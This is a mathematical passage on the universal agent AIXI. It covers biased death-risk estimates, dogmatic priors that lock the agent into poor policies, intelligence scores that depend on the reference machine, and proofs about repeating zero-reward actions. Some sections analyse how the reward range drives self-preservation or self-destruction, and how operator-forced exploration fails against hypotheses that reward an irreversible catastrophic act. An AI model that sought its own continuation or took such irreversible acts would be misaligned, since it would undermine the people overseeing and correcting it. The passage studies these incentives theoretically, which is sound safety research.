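for the probability that no percept follows action a, and interpret it as the chance of dying at that step. AIXI's own estimate is L_ξ(h a), the same quantity for the mixture. If the true environment never ends, this estimate tends to zero along the agent's path, because the forecasts converge to the truth.

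It also tends to zero when the true environment is dangerous. Dividing the percept probabilities of a risky environment μ at each step by their sum gives a safe copy, μ_norm, whose percept probabilities equal those of μ conditional on survival. Whenever the agent survives a step with a chance L of death under μ, the weight of μ relative to μ_norm shrinks by the factor 1 − L. No percept can reverse this, because only the agent's death would favour μ over μ_norm, and the agent cannot update after it dies. With a risk of 1/10 per step, odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of μ become about 38 to 1 against it after 100 steps. Martin and colleagues describe this as an observation selection effect, since the agent observes only histories in which it is alive.

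They then prove that if μ is computable, L_ξ tends to zero along any sequence of actions, whatever the true risk. The safe copy, μ_norm, is then computable too, so it has positive weight in the mixture. The total squared difference between its forecasts and those of ξ is at most K(μ_norm) · ln 2, so the forecasts of ξ approach those of an environment in which the agent never dies.

This is consistent with the theorem that AIXI's estimate of its own value converges to the truth, because that theorem holds only with probability one. In an environment with a constant 1/10 risk of death, the probability of surviving forever is zero, so the theorem makes no claim about histories in which the agent does. The result about death is therefore most informative about agents that have survived for a long time, whose estimates of the risk are too low.

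These estimates can change what the agent does. In the earlier example, the safe action 1 gave a reward of 1/2, while the risky action 2 ended the interaction with probability 1/2 and otherwise gave a reward of 1. Suppose the agent considers only this environment and a copy in which action 2 is harmless. Always taking action 2 is worth 1/3 in the risky environment and 1 in the harmless one. The weighted average of these values exceeds the safe value of 1/2 as long as the risky environment has a weight below 3/4.

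An agent that starts with a weight of 0.7 on the risky environment takes action 2. If it survives ten times, that weight falls to about 0.002, and the agent is almost certain that there was never any danger. If the danger is real, about one in 1,024 of these agents survives ten steps and reaches this false conclusion. An agent that starts with a weight of 0.8 takes action 1 forever. Its weight stays at 0.8 even if there is no danger, because the safe action provides no evidence about the risky one.

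Martin and colleagues make the same point about untried actions with the example of a cliff, where staying on top is always safe and jumping is always fatal. An agent that stays on top becomes certain that it will survive the actions it takes, but may still assign a high probability to dying if it jumps. It could become sure that it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving them.

An AIXI whose universal prior gives enough weight to a harmless jump to high rewards would jump at the first step. So their further claim that AIXI will never jump does not follow for every universal prior, though it is correct for an agent that knows the environment and can get some reward by staying.

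### Why a shift in rewards turns avoidance into seeking

Steps after the interaction ends count as reward 0, even if the other rewards are shifted. Subtracting 1 from every reward before that point moves the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and lowers each policy's value by the expected share of the discount weight on those earlier steps. In the example with two actions, the value of always taking action 1 falls from 1/2 to −1/2. The value of always taking action 2, the risky policy, falls only from 1/3 to 0, because the agent expects to live through only a third of the discounted future, and this policy is now the better one.

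Martin and colleagues prove the two extreme cases for an agent that knows μ. An action that leads to certain death has value 0. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids certain death whenever another action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, every action that may leave the agent alive has negative value, so it chooses certain death whenever some action leads to it. If rewards can be positive or negative, the choice depends on whether the best alternative has a value above 0.

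Adding an explicit state for death, with a reward that shifts along with all the others, removes the effect. Without one, the choice of reward range determines how strongly the agent tries to preserve itself. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that this could serve as a safety device, since an agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

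The proofs do not cover AIXI, which has to learn which actions are deadly. With negative rewards, it would favour actions it considers likely to end the interaction. But each attempt it survived would reduce the weight of the environments in which the attempt was dangerous, so it could come to regard a risky action as harmless.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter wanted AIXI to maximise any utility function over histories, and had to decide how to interpret the missing probability when a hypothesis predicts only the beginning of a history. If the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies, the utility function must also assign a number to each history that stops. If it is a defect of the hypothesis, the history continues, but the hypothesis contains no information about how.

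They represent this ignorance by a set of probability measures called the core of ν. A measure p belongs to the core if p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A. Suppose ν gives a string probability 0.5 and each of its two continuations 0.2. The core then contains every way of dividing the missing 0.1 between the two continuations.

Their value is the Choquet integral, a form of average that also works when probabilities do not add up. For a utility f that is never negative, it is

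∮ f dν = ∫_0^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db,

where ν(f ≥ b) is the probability that ν gives to a utility of at least b. For an ordinary probability measure, this is the usual expected value. For a semimeasure of this kind, it equals the lowest expected value that any measure in the core gives. The agent therefore assumes the worst about whatever its hypotheses leave open, and chooses the policy with the best worst case.

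If rewards are never negative and 0 is one of the possible rewards, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. That is worth the same as death, so the Choquet integral equals the standard value. The two can differ when 0 is not a possible reward. In the example with the two actions, the only rewards are 1/2 and 1. Always taking action 2 has a standard value of 1/3 but a Choquet value of 2/3, because the worst continuation still gives 1/2 at every step, so the agent now prefers action 2 to the safe value of 1/2. If 0 were added to the possible rewards, the Choquet value would return to 1/3, even if the environment never gave that reward.

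Another difference is that adding a constant to every reward does not change the ranking of policies, because the value is a worst case over the measures in the core and the constant changes the expected value under each of them by the same amount. If rewards range from −1 to 0, the missing probability is treated as a reward of −1 forever, so an ending is still the worst outcome.

We can compare the options by changing environment B so that pressing the right button ends the interaction. A third option is Solomonoff's normalisation, which ignores B once B predicts nothing. The table gives the value of pressing right from now on, when A has weight 1/100 and all rewards from 0 to 1 are possible.

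| Treatment of missing probability | Rewards from 0 to 1 (left is worth 0.02) | Rewards from −1 to 0 (left is worth −0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 0.01: press left | 0: press right |
| Ignorance, worst case | 0.01: press left | −0.99: press left |
| Normalisation | 1: press right | 0: press right |

The worst-case rule also has an advantage in computability. If the probabilities and a continuous utility can both be approximated from below, so can the Choquet value. The standard value generally can't be when rewards are negative. This advantage is limited, because the known method for approximating AIXI needs only estimates that converge, from either side.

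The utility function must be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make little difference to it. Otherwise there may be no best policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, rewards are not discounted, and the agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t. It can always get a larger reward by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever.

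Missing probability can mislead even an agent that does not care about reward. Leike considers an entropy-seeking agent, which prefers actions with unpredictable results, and two environments of equal weight. Action α produces a percept with probability 0.1, but the percept reveals which environment is true. Action β produces the same percept in both environments, with probability 0.5. The agent's formula is summed only over the percepts that arrive, which gives about 0.43 bits for α and 0.5 for β, so the agent chooses β and learns nothing about which environment it is in. Normalisation would correct this by giving 1 bit for α and 0 for β.

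Wyeth and Hutter leave the interpretation open. They concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a well-founded normalisation instead, though they know of no canonical one. In the button example, Solomonoff's normalisation would make the agent press the right button even though hypotheses with 99% of the weight predict nothing after that press.

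## How a universal prior can hold AIXI to a bad policy

In the button example, AIXI stayed with a reward of 0.02 because its mixture gave a weight of 99/100 to environment B, in which pressing the right button ends all later reward. That mixture contained only two environments, but a universal prior can be as strongly biased, even though it also gives positive weight to every environment in which the right button is harmless. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, however poor, there is a universal prior under which AIXI keeps to that policy as long as the policy's expected value stays above a small threshold.

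### The dogmatic prior

Let ξ be a universal mixture, ε a threshold above 0, and π a deterministic computable policy. A history is consistent with π if every action in it is the one that π chooses. By the theorem, there is another universal mixture ξ′ under which π(h) is the only optimal action after every history h that is consistent with π and has V^π_ξ(h) > ε. AIXI with ξ′ must therefore take π(h) after each of these histories, however it breaks ties.

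The proof constructs a single environment, ν_π. As long as all the agent's actions agree with π, ν_π produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. From the first departure onwards, it produces a blank observation and a reward of 0 at every step, whatever the agent does. (Leike and Hutter's names for a permanent reward of 0 and a permanent reward of 1 are "hell" and "heaven".) Formally,

ν_π(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = ξ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t)

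if every action agrees with π. If the first departure comes at step k, and every percept from step k on is blank with reward 0, then

ν_π(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = ξ(e_1…e_(k−1) ‖ a_1…a_(k−1)).

In all other cases the probability is 0. An algorithm can approach ξ from below if it can approach the weights from below, and it can check each action against π because π is computable. So ν_π is lower semicomputable and belongs to the class of environments. The new mixture is

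ξ′ = ½ ν_π + (ε/2) ξ.

The constructed prior is universal because it contains ξ, which gives positive weight to every environment. The construction multiplies those weights by ε/2, so they all remain positive.

Next comes the weight of ν_π after a history h that is consistent with π. Write ξ(h) for the probability that ξ gives to the percepts in h, given the actions. Since ν_π(h) = ξ(h),

w(ν_π | h) = ½ ξ(h) / ( ½ ξ(h) + (ε/2) ξ(h) ) = 1/(1+ε).

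The factor ξ(h) cancels, so the weight is the same after every such history, however long. The other term of the mixture has the remaining weight, ε/(1+ε).

Now compare the action α = π(h) with any other action β. If the agent takes α and continues with π, both terms of the mixture give the same value, so

V\*_ξ′(hα) ≥ V^π_ξ(h) > ε.

If it takes β, ν_π pays nothing from then on, and the value under ξ is at most 1. Hence

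V\*_ξ′(hβ) ≤ (1/(1+ε)) · 0 + (ε/(1+ε)) · 1 = ε/(1+ε) < ε.

So α is strictly better than β, which completes the proof.

With ε = 0.01, the mixture is 0.5 ν_π + 0.005 ξ, and the weights stay at about 0.9901 for ν_π and 0.0099 for ξ. Let π be "always press left". Pressing right is worth at most 0.0099, even if ξ predicts with certainty that it would bring full reward forever. If the left button gives 0.02 at every press and ξ has come to predict this, pressing left is worth 0.02. AIXI therefore keeps pressing left, and if the true environment is A, where the right button always gives 1, it misses 98% of the available reward at every step.

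The condition V^π_ξ(h) > ε uses the estimate under ξ, which may be too low until there is enough data on the left button's rewards. A smaller ε removes this difficulty. If the true environment μ is deterministic, its weight within ξ never falls below its starting weight w_μ, so V^π_ξ(h) is at least w_μ · V^π_μ(h). Any ε below 0.02 · w_μ therefore keeps AIXI at the left button from the first step. If the rewards are random, the weight of μ may fall, but the probability that it ever falls to w_μ/1,000 is at most 1/1,000. Dividing ε by a further 1,000 therefore keeps AIXI on the policy forever with probability at least 99.9%, provided the policy's true value never drops below 0.02.

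As long as AIXI follows π, ν_π and ξ make identical forecasts, so ξ′ forecasts the results of pressing left exactly as well as ξ does. The same change of prior would make little difference to a passive predictor, because ξ′ is at least 0.005 · ξ and its log loss therefore exceeds that of ξ by at most 7.6 bits over an infinite sequence. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) also notes that different versions of Solomonoff's prior converge with more data. AIXI never gets the data that would make ξ and ξ′ converge, because it would have to press right to get them.

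Leike gave a second proof that avoids ν_π, which might seem a very strange hypothesis because it contains a copy of the entire universal mixture. For each environment ν, he added a copy that behaves like ν as long as the agent follows π and gives reward 0 after any departure. He then moved a fraction 1 − ε of each original's weight to its copy. No percept can distinguish an original from its copy while the agent follows π, so with ε = 0.01 the odds stay at 99 to 1 in favour of the copy. This proof also works when the class of environments does not contain its own mixture.

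### What AIXI can be held to

A bandit problem offers several levers, called arms, each of which gives random rewards with fixed probabilities. If π is "always pull the third arm" and that arm's average reward is above zero, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI pulling it, even if another arm gives fifty times as much. In a Markov decision process, such a prior can keep AIXI in any loop with an average reward above zero. The argument does not depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Leike and Hutter note that an agent using any mixture over environments that respond to its actions can have the same problem if the weights can be chosen freely.

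The problem can occur even where no mistake is permanent. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the agent can get from any state to any other, so reward can't be unavailable forever, but it can be unavailable for longer than the agent looks ahead. Leike reports that a similar prior can lock AIXI into a poor policy in these environments if AIXI's effective horizon is bounded.

A corollary is that, for every computable policy π and every ε > 0, some universal prior gives an AIXI whose initial value differs from that of π by less than ε in every environment, including incomputable ones. Suppose that discounting is geometric with factor 0.99 and ε is 0.01. Rewards after step 459 carry less than 1% of the total weight, so AIXI only needs to copy π up to that point. There are finitely many histories of at most 459 steps, and V^π_ξ(h) is positive after each of them, because ξ always keeps some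 weight on environments that will give reward. We can therefore construct a dogmatic prior with a second threshold below the smallest of these values. AIXI then copies π for the first 459 steps, and whatever it does later changes the value by less than 0.01.

The second threshold may have to be extremely small, since one of the histories consists of 459 rewards of 0. But it exists, so the corollary covers even a policy that never earns a reward above 0, though only for a limited number of steps. What AIXI does once the value of its policy has fallen to zero is a separate question. An agent with a finite lifetime can copy the policy for its whole life. The policy need not be computable, because a finite table can list everything it does in that time. For every deterministic policy, there is then a universal prior under which it is the only optimal policy along its own histories.

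Ten years later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still gives the dogmatic prior as a notable case in which AIXI does not converge to optimal behaviour.

### Intelligence scores depend on the machine

In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a mathematical measure of intelligence, which they summarised as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The score of a policy π is its average value over all environments, weighted by a universal prior:

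Υ_ξ(π) = Σ_ν w_ν · V^π_ν = V^π_ξ,

where the values are those at the start, before any history. AIXI maximises V_ξ, so it has the highest possible score if the measure uses the same prior. The lowest score belongs to a policy that minimises expected reward. Both extremes lie strictly between 0 and 1, because the class contains an environment that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0.

Leike and Hutter showed that an AIXI with another universal prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They first find a computable policy that is almost as bad as the reward minimiser. A table of the minimiser's actions after every history of up to k steps is enough, because discounting makes the rewards after step k nearly irrelevant when k is large. They then construct a dogmatic prior for this policy. The resulting agent satisfies the definition of AIXI, and its prior gives every environment positive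 weight, but it performs almost as badly as possible by the original measure.

One can also keep the agent and change the measure that scores it. Let a be the first action of some AIXI, and suppose an environment gives reward 0 forever if the first action is a, and 1 forever otherwise. If this environment has a weight of 0.99 and all the old weights are multiplied by 0.01, the AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that begins with a different action scores at least 0.99. A similar choice of prior can bring any computable policy, including one that does nothing, within ε of the highest score.

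For a fixed machine, the score still gives a consistent ranking of policies. But these results rule out the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent regardless of the machine. The score also provides no independent way to tell which AIXI is a good one, because each scores highest under its own prior.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality does not solve the problem, even though its definition does not use weights, because every policy is Pareto optimal, as Leike and Hutter proved. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Before that proof, Hutter's result that AIXI is Pareto optimal under every universal prior counted as evidence that AIXI was a good agent.

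Suppose a policy σ did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. Then there must be a step k at which, after a history h consistent with both policies, they choose different actions while some discounted reward is still to come. Consider an environment that first produces the percepts in h, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent's action at step k is the one π chooses, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment π does better than σ by Γ_k/Γ_1, which contradicts the assumption that σ does at least as well as π in every environment.

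For every rival policy, there is therefore an environment in which π earns more reward. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to contain only h and one action. Leike extended the proof to policies that act at random. Restricting the class to simpler environments helps little, because the environments used in the proof have only finitely many internal states.

Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, including "always press left" and one that gives up after a single zero, so AIXI's Pareto optimality is no evidence in its favour. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, one that depends on the choice of universal machine.

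### How unnatural the prior is

One objection to these results is that nobody would choose such a machine. The objection can be made precise by measuring how many bits it takes for one machine to imitate another. Let U be an ordinary reference machine and U′ the machine that gives the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the length of the program (the compiler) needed for each to imitate the other.

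| Compiler | Length in bits, at most |
|---|---|
| Makes U′ imitate U | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |
| Makes U imitate U′ | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant |

The first bound is 7 bits for ε = 0.01 and 20 bits for ε = 0.000001. The second depends mainly on the complexity of the policy, because K(U), the length of the reference machine's description of itself, does not change.

One could require a natural machine to have short compilers to and from a reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. The bounds also suggest that, unless the limit on compiler length were very strict, it would exclude dogmatism about complicated policies more easily than dogmatism about simple ones. A policy such as "always press left" has a very short description, so a machine that is dogmatic about it can have short compilers in both directions.

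In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller tried to do without a reference machine by averaging over all universal machines, using weights that nobody would have to choose. He hoped to get the weights from a random process that moves between machines and favours moves where the compiler is shorter. A stationary distribution of this process, meaning a set of probabilities that further moves leave unchanged, would give high weight to machines that are easy to imitate. But the process is transient, which means it eventually leaves each machine for good, so it has no stationary distribution. Some smaller sets of machines do have one, but relabelling the outputs of all the machines in such a set gives another set that is just as suitable, so none is the natural choice.

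Legg and Joel Veness proposed a different requirement, symmetry, under which a policy that acts entirely at random has an intelligence score of 1/2. A prior meets it if each environment is paired with a copy in which every reward r becomes 1 − r, and both have the same weight. Such a prior can still be dogmatic. Suppose one environment gives a reward of 0.02 for pressing left, and 0 forever after a single press of the right button. Its mirror image gives 0.98 for pressing left, and 1 forever after a single press of the right button. Each has weight 0.498, and a symmetric universal mixture has the remaining 0.004. With geometric discounting at 0.99, AIXI presses left first, because this loses little reward and reveals which of the two it may be in. If it receives 0.02, the mirror image is ruled out and the first environment holds more than 99% of the weight. AIXI then keeps pressing left as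 long as the reward stays at 0.02.

A computable version of AIXI may fail even if its prior gives every program the right weight. Hutter's AIXItl searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, that a program never overstates the value of its own policy. Among the programs that pass this test, it follows the one that claims the highest value. Leike constructed a universal machine on which no program ever passes. Alongside its normal work, this machine searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. If it found one, it would output a claimed value of 2 for every program, although no value can exceed 1. A proof that some program never overstates its value would therefore also prove that Peano arithmetic contains no contradiction, and Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this unless it is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the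 search never succeeds, so every program prints exactly what it prints on the ordinary machine and has the same weight. The two machines then give the same prior, but on Leike's machine AIXItl has no policy to follow.

### Forcing the agent to explore

An operator could keep the prior and override the agent's actions during a learning phase, making it try actions it would otherwise avoid. This works against ν_π because, in environment A, one forced press of the right button brings a reward of 1, which has probability zero under ν_π. The weight of ν_π then drops to zero, and AIXI can act on ξ's updated predictions.

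But the operator does not know how long the phase has to last. A modified ν_π could copy ξ for the first T steps whatever the agent does, and give reward 0 forever only if the agent departs from π after step T. A learning phase of T steps leaves the weight of this environment at 1/(1+ε), and the proof works as before from step T + 1. A longer phase would expose this bias, but another prior could contain the same bias with a larger T. The operator could not detect it from the agent's behaviour during the phase, because the operator chooses the actions.

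Other hypotheses are too dangerous to test. A prior might give a large weight to a world that fits everything observed so far, but where some catastrophic and irreversible act would bring full reward forever. The only direct test is to commit the act. If the operator avoids it, the hypothesis keeps its weight, and the agent may commit the act after the learning phase ends. Forced exploration is therefore better suited to tasks that restart after a mistake, such as computer games, than to a world where some actions are irreversible.

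### Accepting the caution

A defender of AIXI can also accept the behaviour, because staying is the correct choice given the weights. Any agent that relies on a prior can make bad decisions if the prior is bad.

Requiring the same minimum of exploration under every prior would also be unwise. Suppose two theories of physics fit all the data so far, and an experiment would distinguish them but destroy the world if the first theory is true. Whether to run the experiment has to depend on how probable the first theory is, so an agent that ran it regardless would be reckless under some priors.

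This defence holds if the weights are reasonable, but a universal prior guarantees only that they are positive. In the dogmatic prior, the 99% weight on losing all reward comes entirely from the choice of U′, and neither evidence nor simplicity on the reference machine supports it.

An ordinary programming language with no added bias may be enough to avoid a dogmatic prior. In such a language, a program for "environment μ, but with zero reward after any departure from π" needs the code for μ and π and a few instructions to compare actions. If the additions take 20 bits, this hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of μ, whereas the dogmatic prior puts the odds at 99 to 1 in its favour. A program that gives full reward after a departure is about equally long, so the two modified hypotheses roughly balance. This estimate is encouraging but not a proof, because it compares only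 a few hypotheses and AIXI's choice depends on the total weight of all of them.

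## Why AIXI does not repeat a lowest-reward action forever

A dogmatic prior is guaranteed to hold AIXI to a policy only while the policy's expected value stays above the threshold ε. If the left button never gives any reward, its expected value eventually falls below every threshold, and the guarantee no longer applies. AIXI does stop pressing the button under every universal prior, but the loss of the guarantee alone does not show this, because the right button may have an equally low expected value.

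### The claim and its origins

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent's lifetime is infinite, so that Γ_t is above 0 at every step. Let a be one of at least two actions, and suppose that, after any history, the percepts that arrive while the agent keeps taking a follow a computable probability measure. Then, with probability one, there is no step from which AIXI takes a forever and receives reward 0 every time. The environment may respond to the other actions in any way.

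Leike and Hutter come close to this in a remark on the dogmatic prior. They write that AIXI deviates from the prescribed policy only if it expects very little reward from following it, since it then has little to lose. This leaves open whether AIXI does deviate once it expects very little. In an online discussion of their paper, a reader guessed that it would, because if AIXI kept receiving no reward, the reward it expected from following the policy would fall below the reward it expected from deviating, which has a small chance of leading somewhere better.

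The published proof closest to the one below is Leike's proof that no AIXI is computable. Suppose an algorithm could compute AIXI's policy. Then some computable environment pays 0 as long as the agent follows that policy, and 1 forever after any departure. AIXI always follows its own policy, so it would receive 0 in this environment and learn to expect 0. But its mixture keeps a positive weight on this environment, where departing is worth 1, so AIXI would eventually prefer to depart, which is a contradiction. The proof below adapts this argument to the repetition of a single action and takes its remaining steps from known results.

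The claim holds only if the agent's lifetime is infinite. For an agent that lives for m steps, Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior under which every policy is optimal. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The prior comes from a machine that treats the first m bits of its program as a mask and swaps the agent's action at each step where the mask has a 1. The machine then passes the resulting actions to an ordinary universal machine, which runs the rest of the program. Because the masks are random, averaging over them makes the first m percepts independent of the agent's actions. Every action then looks equally good during those m steps, so an AIXI that breaks ties in favour of a lowest-reward action may repeat it for its whole lifetime.

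### The proof when the percepts are fixed

In the simplest case, action a always brings a blank observation and a reward of 0. Suppose that AIXI takes a at every step after step T. Let h_t be the history of the first t steps, and let ξ(h_t) be the probability that the universal mixture assigns to the percepts in h_t, given the actions in h_t.

Consider an environment G that first produces the percepts in h_T, whatever the agent does. After step T it gives blank observations and zeros as long as the agent takes a, and at the first other action it begins to pay 1 forever. A program for G needs only a finite list of percepts and a simple rule, so G is computable and has a positive starting weight w_G. G predicts correctly every percept that arrives, so after h_t its weight is w_G/ξ(h_t). If the agent now takes another action, it gets a value of 1 in G and at least 0 in every other environment.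 Hence

V\*_ξ(h_t) ≥ w_G/ξ(h_t).

AIXI's policy attains this optimal value, but the policy also consists, by assumption, of taking a forever as long as the zeros last. As in passive prediction, ξ(h_t) approaches a positive limit L, and ξ gives the zeros a probability of L/ξ(h_t) of continuing forever. If they do, AIXI receives nothing more. In every other case its value is at most 1, so

V\*_ξ(h_t) ≤ 1 − L/ξ(h_t).

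(If AIXI breaks ties at random, the bound applies to a policy that always breaks them in favour of a, which has the same value.) Putting the two bounds together and multiplying by ξ(h_t) gives

w_G ≤ ξ(h_t) − L

at every step after T. But the right-hand side tends to zero while w_G is a fixed positive number. AIXI therefore cannot take a forever.

The difference ξ(h_t) − L is the prior probability that the zeros last for t steps and then give way to something else. It includes all the hypotheses that favour continuing with a, such as "a gives reward from its thousandth press" and "a gives reward from its millionth press". Each of these is refuted when the predicted reward does not arrive, and their total weight is finite, so those not yet refuted eventually weigh less than G. AIXI cannot refute G by repeating a, because only a departure from a would test it. Under the dogmatic prior, an untested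 threat keeps AIXI from changing its behaviour, whereas here the untested prospect of reward leads it to depart from a.

### Random percepts

If the observations are random, the weight of an environment like G can fall, because G may have given a lower probability than ξ to what happened. One can avoid this with the device behind the dogmatic prior, an environment that copies ξ itself. Define C so that it gives percepts the same probabilities as ξ until the agent takes an action other than a after step T. From that action on, C produces blank observations and a reward of 1. Like ν_π, C belongs to the class whenever an algorithm can approach the prior's weights from below, and its weight stays at the starting value w_C, whatever the percepts are, as long as the agent repeats a after step T. So V\*_ξ(h_t) is at least w_C at every step after T. This bound counts every other environment as worth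 at least 0, so it relies on rewards that are never negative, an assumption that *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) also makes for its results about value. (For weights that no algorithm can approach from below, one can build C from the true measure instead of ξ. Its weight may then fall, but with probability one it stays above some positive number.)

Next, the expected value has to tend to zero. There are only countably many finite histories, so it is enough to show for each finite history h_T that AIXI has probability zero of repeating a forever after it without reward. Let E be the event that AIXI does this. If E had positive probability, three things would happen on the histories where E occurs.

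1. The true probability of E, given the history so far, would tend to 1. This is Lévy's zero–one law: as the evidence accumulates, the probability of an event that will in fact occur tends to 1, except on histories of total probability zero.
2. The probability that ξ gives to E would also tend to 1. By assumption, some computable environment matches the true probabilities of the percepts as long as the agent takes a after h_T. The mixture dominates that environment, so their forecasts of the whole future merge by the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins.
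3. AIXI's expected value would tend to 0, because it can receive a reward only if E fails.

But the expected value never falls below w_C, so E has probability zero.

The proof needs the zero–one law because a run of zeros need not mean that action a was worthless from the start. Suppose a machine is broken with probability 1/2 and otherwise pays 1 at each press with probability 1/10. At first, the true expected reward from a press is 0.05. After 100 zeros, the probability that the machine works is about 0.00003, and the expected reward from the next press is below 0.000003. If the machine were certain to work, an endless run of zeros would have probability zero, and no proof would be needed.

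Because merging covers the entire future, the claim holds even if the effective horizon keeps growing. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter called convergence for an unbounded horizon somewhat surprising and good news for AIXI, but added that it can be slow. The proof does not bound how long AIXI may repeat action a before trying another.

### An example with three hypotheses

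An agent that counts only the next reward makes the calculation short. Suppose it has two actions, a and b, and considers three hypotheses:

- H, with weight 0.50: a pays 1 half of the time, at random, and b always pays 0.
- Z, with weight 0.49: both actions always pay 0.
- G, with weight 0.01: a always pays 0 and b always pays 1.

The expected reward from a is half the weight of H, and the expected reward from b is the weight of G. Each reward of zero from a halves the weight of H relative to the other two.

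| Zeros received from a | Weight of H | Expected reward from a | Expected reward from b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.019 |

After five zeros the agent switches to b because a's expected reward has fallen. It has learned almost nothing in favour of b, whose expected reward has less than doubled.

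Now suppose that a gives a reward of 0.03 in both Z and G, and the agent observes this reward. H allows only rewards of 0 and 1, so its weight drops to zero, leaving 0.98 for Z and 0.02 for G. The agent then expects 0.03 from a and 0.02 from b. Further rewards of 0.03 cannot change these weights, because Z and G both predict them, so the agent never switches to b, even if G is true. If a gave 0.015 instead, the agent would switch after observing that reward once.

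Without G, and with the same zero rewards, the agent repeats action a forever, because even after 100 zeros it expects about 4 × 10^(−31) from a and exactly 0 from b. An agent can therefore update its weights correctly, maximise expected reward and still repeat an action that gives no reward forever. It switches only if its prior gives weight to a hypothesis in which another action gives reward, as a universal prior always does.

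Even with G, three hypotheses are not enough. If Z is true, the agent presses b after five zeros, receives another 0 and rules out G. It then expects no reward from b and a little from a, so it returns to a forever. But however many times b has failed, a universal prior still includes an environment in which b gives a reward from the next press onward.

The proof only needs the mixture to give positive weight to an environment that matches the true percepts while the agent takes a, so that the forecasts merge, and to an environment like C for each step T. A mixture smaller than the full class of computable hypotheses would have the same property if it included these environments.

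### The boundary between zero and a small reward

The bound w_C also applies to actions that give positive reward. Suppose AIXI takes such an action a forever from step T on. Its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value and never falls below w_C, so in the long run the true value of repeating a must be at least w_C, up to an error that tends to zero. If repeating a has a value less than w_C, AIXI takes a different action at some point.

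For the dogmatic prior, this leaves a gap between two thresholds. Suppose the prior is the mixture ½ ν_π + (ε/2) ξ with ε = 0.01, the policy π is "always press left", and C, starting from the first step, has weight 2^(−50) within ξ. C then keeps a weight of about 9 × 10^(−18) in the mixture as long as AIXI presses left. AIXI continues to press left while the policy's value under ξ is above 0.01. It cannot do so forever if the true value remains below about 9 × 10^(−18) by some fixed margin. Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on what ξ predicts for the right button. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* states the condition for staying in terms of the policy's true value, which must not be too small, but how small it can be depends on the prior.

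A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI repeating an action that always gives the same positive reward, however small. If the left button gives a reward of one billionth at every press, a dogmatic prior with a smaller ε can keep AIXI pressing it. Only a value of zero lies below the bound for every universal prior.

The bound also depends on when AIXI starts repeating the action, because a program for C has to specify the step T. Specifying a step near one million takes up to about 30 bits, which can reduce w_C by a factor of a billion. A reward too small to keep AIXI repeating the action from the start might therefore be enough later. A reward of 0 is never enough, because w_C is positive for every T.

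Occasional rewards can also keep AIXI repeating an action. Suppose the left button gives a reward of 0.02 at every thousandth press and 0 otherwise, and discounting is geometric with factor 0.99. The value of continuing to press left is lowest just after a reward, when it is about 9 × 10^(−9). A dogmatic prior with a small enough ε can therefore keep AIXI pressing left forever. The reader who guessed that AIXI would break out saw this problem too, and pointed out that stray rewards, caused by something like a cosmic ray, might make it impossible to punish AIXI consistently enough.

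Suppose instead that the gaps between rewards grow without limit, with the button giving a reward only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. With the same discounting, the value of pressing left comes arbitrarily close to zero in the long gaps, so it repeatedly falls below w_C by a fixed margin. AIXI therefore cannot press this button forever, even though it would receive infinitely many rewards by doing so. The result depends on the value of continuing, and a reward of 0 at every step is only the clearest case in which that value vanishes.

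The claim that AIXI does not repeat a lowest-reward action forever does not extend to policies that only nearly maximise value. Leike considers policies whose value under ξ is always within some tolerance of the optimum, and shows that an algorithm can approximate such a policy in the limit. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, once AIXI has seen enough zeros from the left button, the whole advantage of leaving it is below 0.01. A policy with a tolerance of 0.01 may then press the left button forever, because the loss at every step is within its tolerance. An approximation keeps the guarantee only if its tolerance eventually falls below the advantage of leaving.

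### What AIXI does after it leaves

AIXI stops repeating action a because some environments in its mixture reward it for stopping, though the true environment may not be one of them. Suppose there are only two buttons, a dead one that always gives a reward of 0 and a fatal one that ends the interaction. Under every universal prior, AIXI eventually presses the fatal button with probability one. It loses nothing by its own measure, because it counts the end of the interaction as a reward of 0 from then on. A designer who thinks some outcomes are worse than a reward of 0 would have to build that judgement into the rewards.

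With three buttons, AIXI can miss out on reward. Suppose a gives reward 0, b ends the interaction, and c gives reward 1 at every press. The claim implies that AIXI will not press a forever, but it doesn't determine whether AIXI tries b or c first. If the prior gives more weight to environments in which b brings high reward, AIXI presses b and never learns that c gives reward.

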